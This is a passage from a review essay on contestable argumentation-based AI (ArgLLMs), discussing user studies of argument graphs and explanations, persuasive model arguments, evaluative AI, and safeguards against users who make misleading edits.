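| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 61% (54 people) | 63% (6 people) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 60% (38 people) | 77% (6 people) |

Gorur and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, but they measured how close the forecasts were to the outside estimates, not to the actual outcomes. They ran no significance tests, and two of the coherent groups had only six people. They also used the same estimates to choose which forecasts to keep. A visitor whose arguments favoured Labour had to forecast more than 95% to stay in the average, which would pull it towards 95% whether or not coherent people forecast better.

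In a second test, four language models forecast the 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open directly, and an ArgLLM built on each model argued about the same claims from a neutral root. Gorur and colleagues found that, with one argument on each side, the direct forecasts were more accurate when they agreed with the ArgLLM's graph. Keeping only those forecasts, 59% of the total, raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 69% to 80%. Llama 3's rose from 75% to 82%, with 44% kept, and Mistral's and Mixtral's rose by three points each. The figures imply that GPT-4o mini was right on only about 53% of the discarded forecasts.

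The historian could then treat any difference between the graph and the model's direct answer as a sign to check that claim more closely. But the 2,923 claims came from 595 questions, many of them multiple-choice. If each question had one correct answer, about 80% of the claims were false, and a model that always answered "false" would have done about as well as the filtered forecasts. The test needs repeating on a balanced set of true and false claims.

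In the third test, Gorur and colleagues studied whether people notice incoherence in someone else's forecast. They recruited 100 people online and showed each of them four small debates, along with the votes and forecast of a fictional forecaster called Alex in each debate. Participants said whether they agreed with the forecast. Only 46 people passed all the attention checks, which left 184 answers.

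| Alex's forecast | Participant agreed | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent with Alex's votes | 44 | 12 |
| Incoherent with Alex's votes | 76 | 52 |

Participants accepted 79% of the coherent forecasts and 59% of the incoherent ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the mismatch. Some of the disagreement may be due to the rule. A third of Alex's forecasts were exactly 50%, which is coherent under the rule only when the arguments balance, but 50% is a sensible forecast for a tennis match between two unknown players. Participants also agreed with the rule more often on complicated debates than on simple ones, which Gorur and colleagues hadn't expected.

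More than half the participants failed at least one attention check, even though the debates had only a few arguments. A patient or a loan applicant has more reason to read carefully than someone paid a few pounds for a survey, but might have to read an ArgLLM graph much larger than Alex's debates.

### Does drawing a graph help?

Researchers often assume that people find argument graphs intuitive. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested this with 98 master's students in Belgrade who had no background in argumentation theory. The students read short sets of arguments and rated each argument's strength from 1 to 4. Of the 98, 57 also saw a graph showing which arguments attacked which, and the other 41 had only the text.

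The clearest results concern anonymity, the principle that an argument's strength should depend on its place in the graph, not on its content. In one task, two historians with conflicting accounts both contradict Roger's statement about a painter's marriages. In another, two detectives with conflicting accounts both contradict a murder suspect's son. Since the two graphs have the same shape, Roger's statement and the son's should get the same rating. Across five such pairs of tasks, 7% to 49% of students given only text followed the principle, compared with 49% to 74% of those given a graph.

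The graph clearly helped students apply the rule. It is less clear that a graph would help users correct an ArgLLM, because finding a mistake requires reading what the arguments say. Someone who trusts detectives more than historians, for example, has a good reason to judge arguments by their content, even though this breaks the anonymity principle. If a graph draws attention to the links and away from the content, it could even make a false argument easier to miss, which Vesic and colleagues' tasks weren't designed to test. The tasks also covered principles that DF-QuAD doesn't follow. Under one of these, maximality, every unattacked argument has full strength, whereas an unattacked argument in an ArgLLM keeps its base score unless something supports it.

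*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two experiments on the same subject. Graphs again improved compliance with the original principles, especially among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, but they didn't improve compliance with the principles added in the second experiment. A brief tutorial helped with several principles. People who weren't given a graph also did better after drawing their own, which suggests that users might understand an ArgLLM's graph better if they helped build it.

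Participants had particular trouble with a principle about defence. One argument defends another by attacking its attacker. For example, the remark that few researchers have looked defends the claim about milk. The researchers suspect that ordinary people think about defence quite differently from specialists. If so, users may misjudge how an edit in the second layer will affect the claim, even though the formula handles such edits consistently.

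*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) compared people's judgements of 60 arguments with six formal rules that classify arguments without scoring them. Two of the rules predicted people's judgements best. The comparison didn't include rules like DF-QuAD, which start from base scores.

Some users may prefer not to work on a graph. In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021), twenty people analysed political debates using a text editor and a graph editor, and the researchers found trade-offs between the two. This supports Dejl and colleagues' decision to let ArgLLM-App users type an objection into a chat.

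### Understanding the numbers

Users also have to understand what a score means. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied this with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read case notes for fictional patients, along with a cancer risk from the prediction tool QCancer and an explanation of which details had affected that risk most.

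The explanations came from two methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. SHAP averages a detail's effect over many combinations of the other details. Occlusion-1 replaces one detail with a healthy patient's value and measures how much the risk changes. The researchers always showed SHAP as a chart, but showed Occlusion-1 as a chart to some people and as text to others.

| Average rating of own understanding, 0 to 10 | Public | Medical students |
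|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Among the public, the simpler method had no advantage when shown as a chart, but the same information scored about a point higher as text. Among medical students, the format of the Occlusion-1 explanations made little difference. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, but their results support this better for the public than for the students.

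Few participants could pick the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, regardless of what they thought they understood. The published odds imply that a typical participant had a 24% to 39% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 25% from guessing. Only the medical students reading Occlusion-1 explanations did reliably better than chance.

The percentage given for each detail about a patient is the drop in risk if that detail alone were different. One wrong option was that it is the detail's share of the patient's risk. In the study's example, a 65-year-old smoker has a 31.9% risk of cancer, and the text explanation attributes 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to her age. These figures can't be shares of her risk because they add up to more than the total.

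Most participants could still name the most important detail. In the public group, 72% got at least three out of four right, as did 86% of the students. They could find the biggest number without knowing what it measured. Something similar could easily happen with an ArgLLM. A user may see that one argument scores 0.9 and another 0.6 without realising that each score combines truth and relevance, or that a claim's final strength is not its probability of being true. The attributions that would point the user to the most influential arguments are even harder to interpret.

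These results are also evidence against judging ArgLLMs by asking users how well they understood the graph. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it affected their behaviour. They also describe a study of British GPs who, after seeing QCancer's estimate, changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, a chart explaining the estimate didn't make GPs trust or use the tool more. People who are reluctant to take a tool's advice may also be uninterested in correcting it.

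### Persuasive arguments for the wrong side

One side of an ArgLLM's graph contains arguments for the wrong answer, and language models can be persuasive. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 psychology study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 convinced people to give up conspiracy beliefs. GPT-4 gave detailed counterarguments tailored to what each person had said.

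The model in that study argued against false beliefs, but a persuasive style can also make a false claim more convincing. An ArgLLM's arguments should be less dangerous because they are short, they don't respond to the individual reader, and each appears beside an opposing argument. The opposing argument offers less protection if either one is badly written or has an undeserved score. A patient who sees a fluent argument scored 0.9 beside a clumsy one scored 0.5 may believe the first because of its fluency and score, even though neither is evidence that it is true.

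Some evidence suggests that people decide better when their exchange with an AI is more structured. Musi and colleagues report that people made more accurate decisions about graduate admissions when Ma and colleagues (2025) made an AI assistant follow principles of deliberation. This is encouraging for ArgLLMs, although talking to an assistant is a different task from editing scores. Musi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models struggle to take in a valid counterargument without changing their whole position. Editing a graph directly avoids that problem, because every argument and score that the user leaves alone stays the same.

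They propose language models that question people instead of answering them. They prompted three models to play four parrots, each of which challenges the user in a different way. When a child wanted help persuading her parents to buy a smartphone because all her friends had new ones, the parrots asked what was wrong with her old phone and whether her parents would be convinced by what her friends had. The paper gives sample conversations but no test with users. Before recalculating a verdict, an ArgLLM could similarly ask anyone who changes a score to explain why.

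### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which sets out several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each and leaves the decision to the person. Yin, Miller and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) that when a system gives a recommendation and then justifies it, people can become fixed on that recommendation and either accept or dismiss it without much thought. Weighing the evidence themselves should keep them more involved.

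Yin and colleagues want to build such systems from argument graphs with weighted links. Their medical example has symptoms at the bottom, possible diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. They stress that it isn't clinically validated. A high fever might support a diagnosis of viral pneumonia, which supports anti-viral drugs. With every base score at 0.5 and every link at full weight, anti-virals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. A doctor would see the ranking along with the evidence and could dispute any score or link.

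The tie happens to suit the idea, because the doctor has to choose between the top two. If anti-virals had scored 0.45, the list would have looked much like a recommendation. Yin and colleagues say a ranking expresses the system's preferences and isn't a final decision, but a busy doctor may treat it as one. They also say it is unclear whether the existing formulas keep a ranking stable when scores change slightly, so a small edit could change which option comes first.

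Their paper sets out a research programme and has no user test. It mentions two earlier systems. The one by Le and colleagues measures how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, and the one by Ermellino and colleagues uses language models to write the evidence. An ArgLLM already produces evidence on both sides, so a designer could try evaluative AI just by hiding the scores and the verdict until the user has decided.

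In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose more interactive systems that reason "with humans rather than for them". In their example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, which is a reason not to give them the drug. This new argument attacks the one about effectiveness, and the recommendation may change. The system would also link each argument to its source text so that the physician could check it, and it would revise its arguments over several rounds. Unlike Miller's system, which would leave the physician to reach her own conclusion, this one reaches a conclusion and revises it with her.

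Vasileiou and colleagues' paper is a position paper, like the one on evaluative AI, and Toni co-authored both. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either alone, how easily people can locate and correct mistakes, or whether the process increases mental effort. They call adapting existing evaluation methods to contestable systems a big open challenge.

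In a fairly simple first experiment, researchers could take a few hundred claims with known answers, build a graph for each, and plant a false argument or an unjustified score in some of the graphs. One group of participants would edit the graphs, a second would read the model's chain of thought and give their own verdicts, and a third would have only the claim and a search engine. The researchers would count how many wrong verdicts each group corrected, how many right ones it made wrong, and how long it took. Hiding the system's verdict from half of the first group would also test evaluative AI.

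### Users who are mistaken or have a stake

All of this assumes that users want the right answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some may supply misleading or low-quality evidence, deliberately or by accident. As partial safeguards, they suggest restricting who may contribute or giving less weight to less trusted users.

The second safeguard would stop some bad edits. In the earlier example of a repeated argument, a second supporting argument, scored 0.6, raised a neutral claim from 0.45 to 0.57 and changed the verdict to true. If a lobbyist adds that argument and the system multiplies its score by a trust weight of 0.2, the argument's score drops to 0.12, the claim scores about 0.47 and the verdict stays false.

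If the system didn't recognise a historian as an expert and gave her the same weight, her argument would fail too, even if it rested on a genuine index of prohibited books. In this graph, an argument scored at 0.6 would not change the verdict if its contributor's trust weight were below about 0.42. The lobbyist can get round his low weight by repeating himself. Three arguments at 0.12 each raise the claim to 0.51, which makes the verdict true again, so a system with trust weights would still need to detect duplicates.

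Excluding everyone with a stake wouldn't work either, because it would exclude the loan applicant, and the legal right to contest exists for people in her position. She may also be the only person who knows that her career break was parental leave. A better arrangement would let her submit arguments and evidence while someone else sets the scores. That person shouldn't be the lending officer who refused her, because the officer has a stake in having been right. On a public fact-checking site, nobody has a special claim to be heard, so an editor could review proposals from anyone.

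The reviewer should score a new argument before learning how it would affect the verdict. Otherwise she could pick a score because she likes the result, a mistake that the tools for suggesting edits make more likely. After scoring the argument, she could check how close the score is to the point where the verdict changes. If a small difference in the score would change the verdict, a second reviewer could score the argument independently.

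The system also needs to record more than the final edit. A user with a slider can try twenty settings and submit the only one that reverses the verdict, and if only that change is recorded, it would look like an ordinary correction. A fuller log would include the attempts, the old and new scores, the reason and evidence for the change, the names of the contester and the reviewer, and the verdicts before and after. In cases where the correct verdict later becomes known, an organisation could use the log to count how many wrong verdicts its users had corrected and how many right ones they had overturned.
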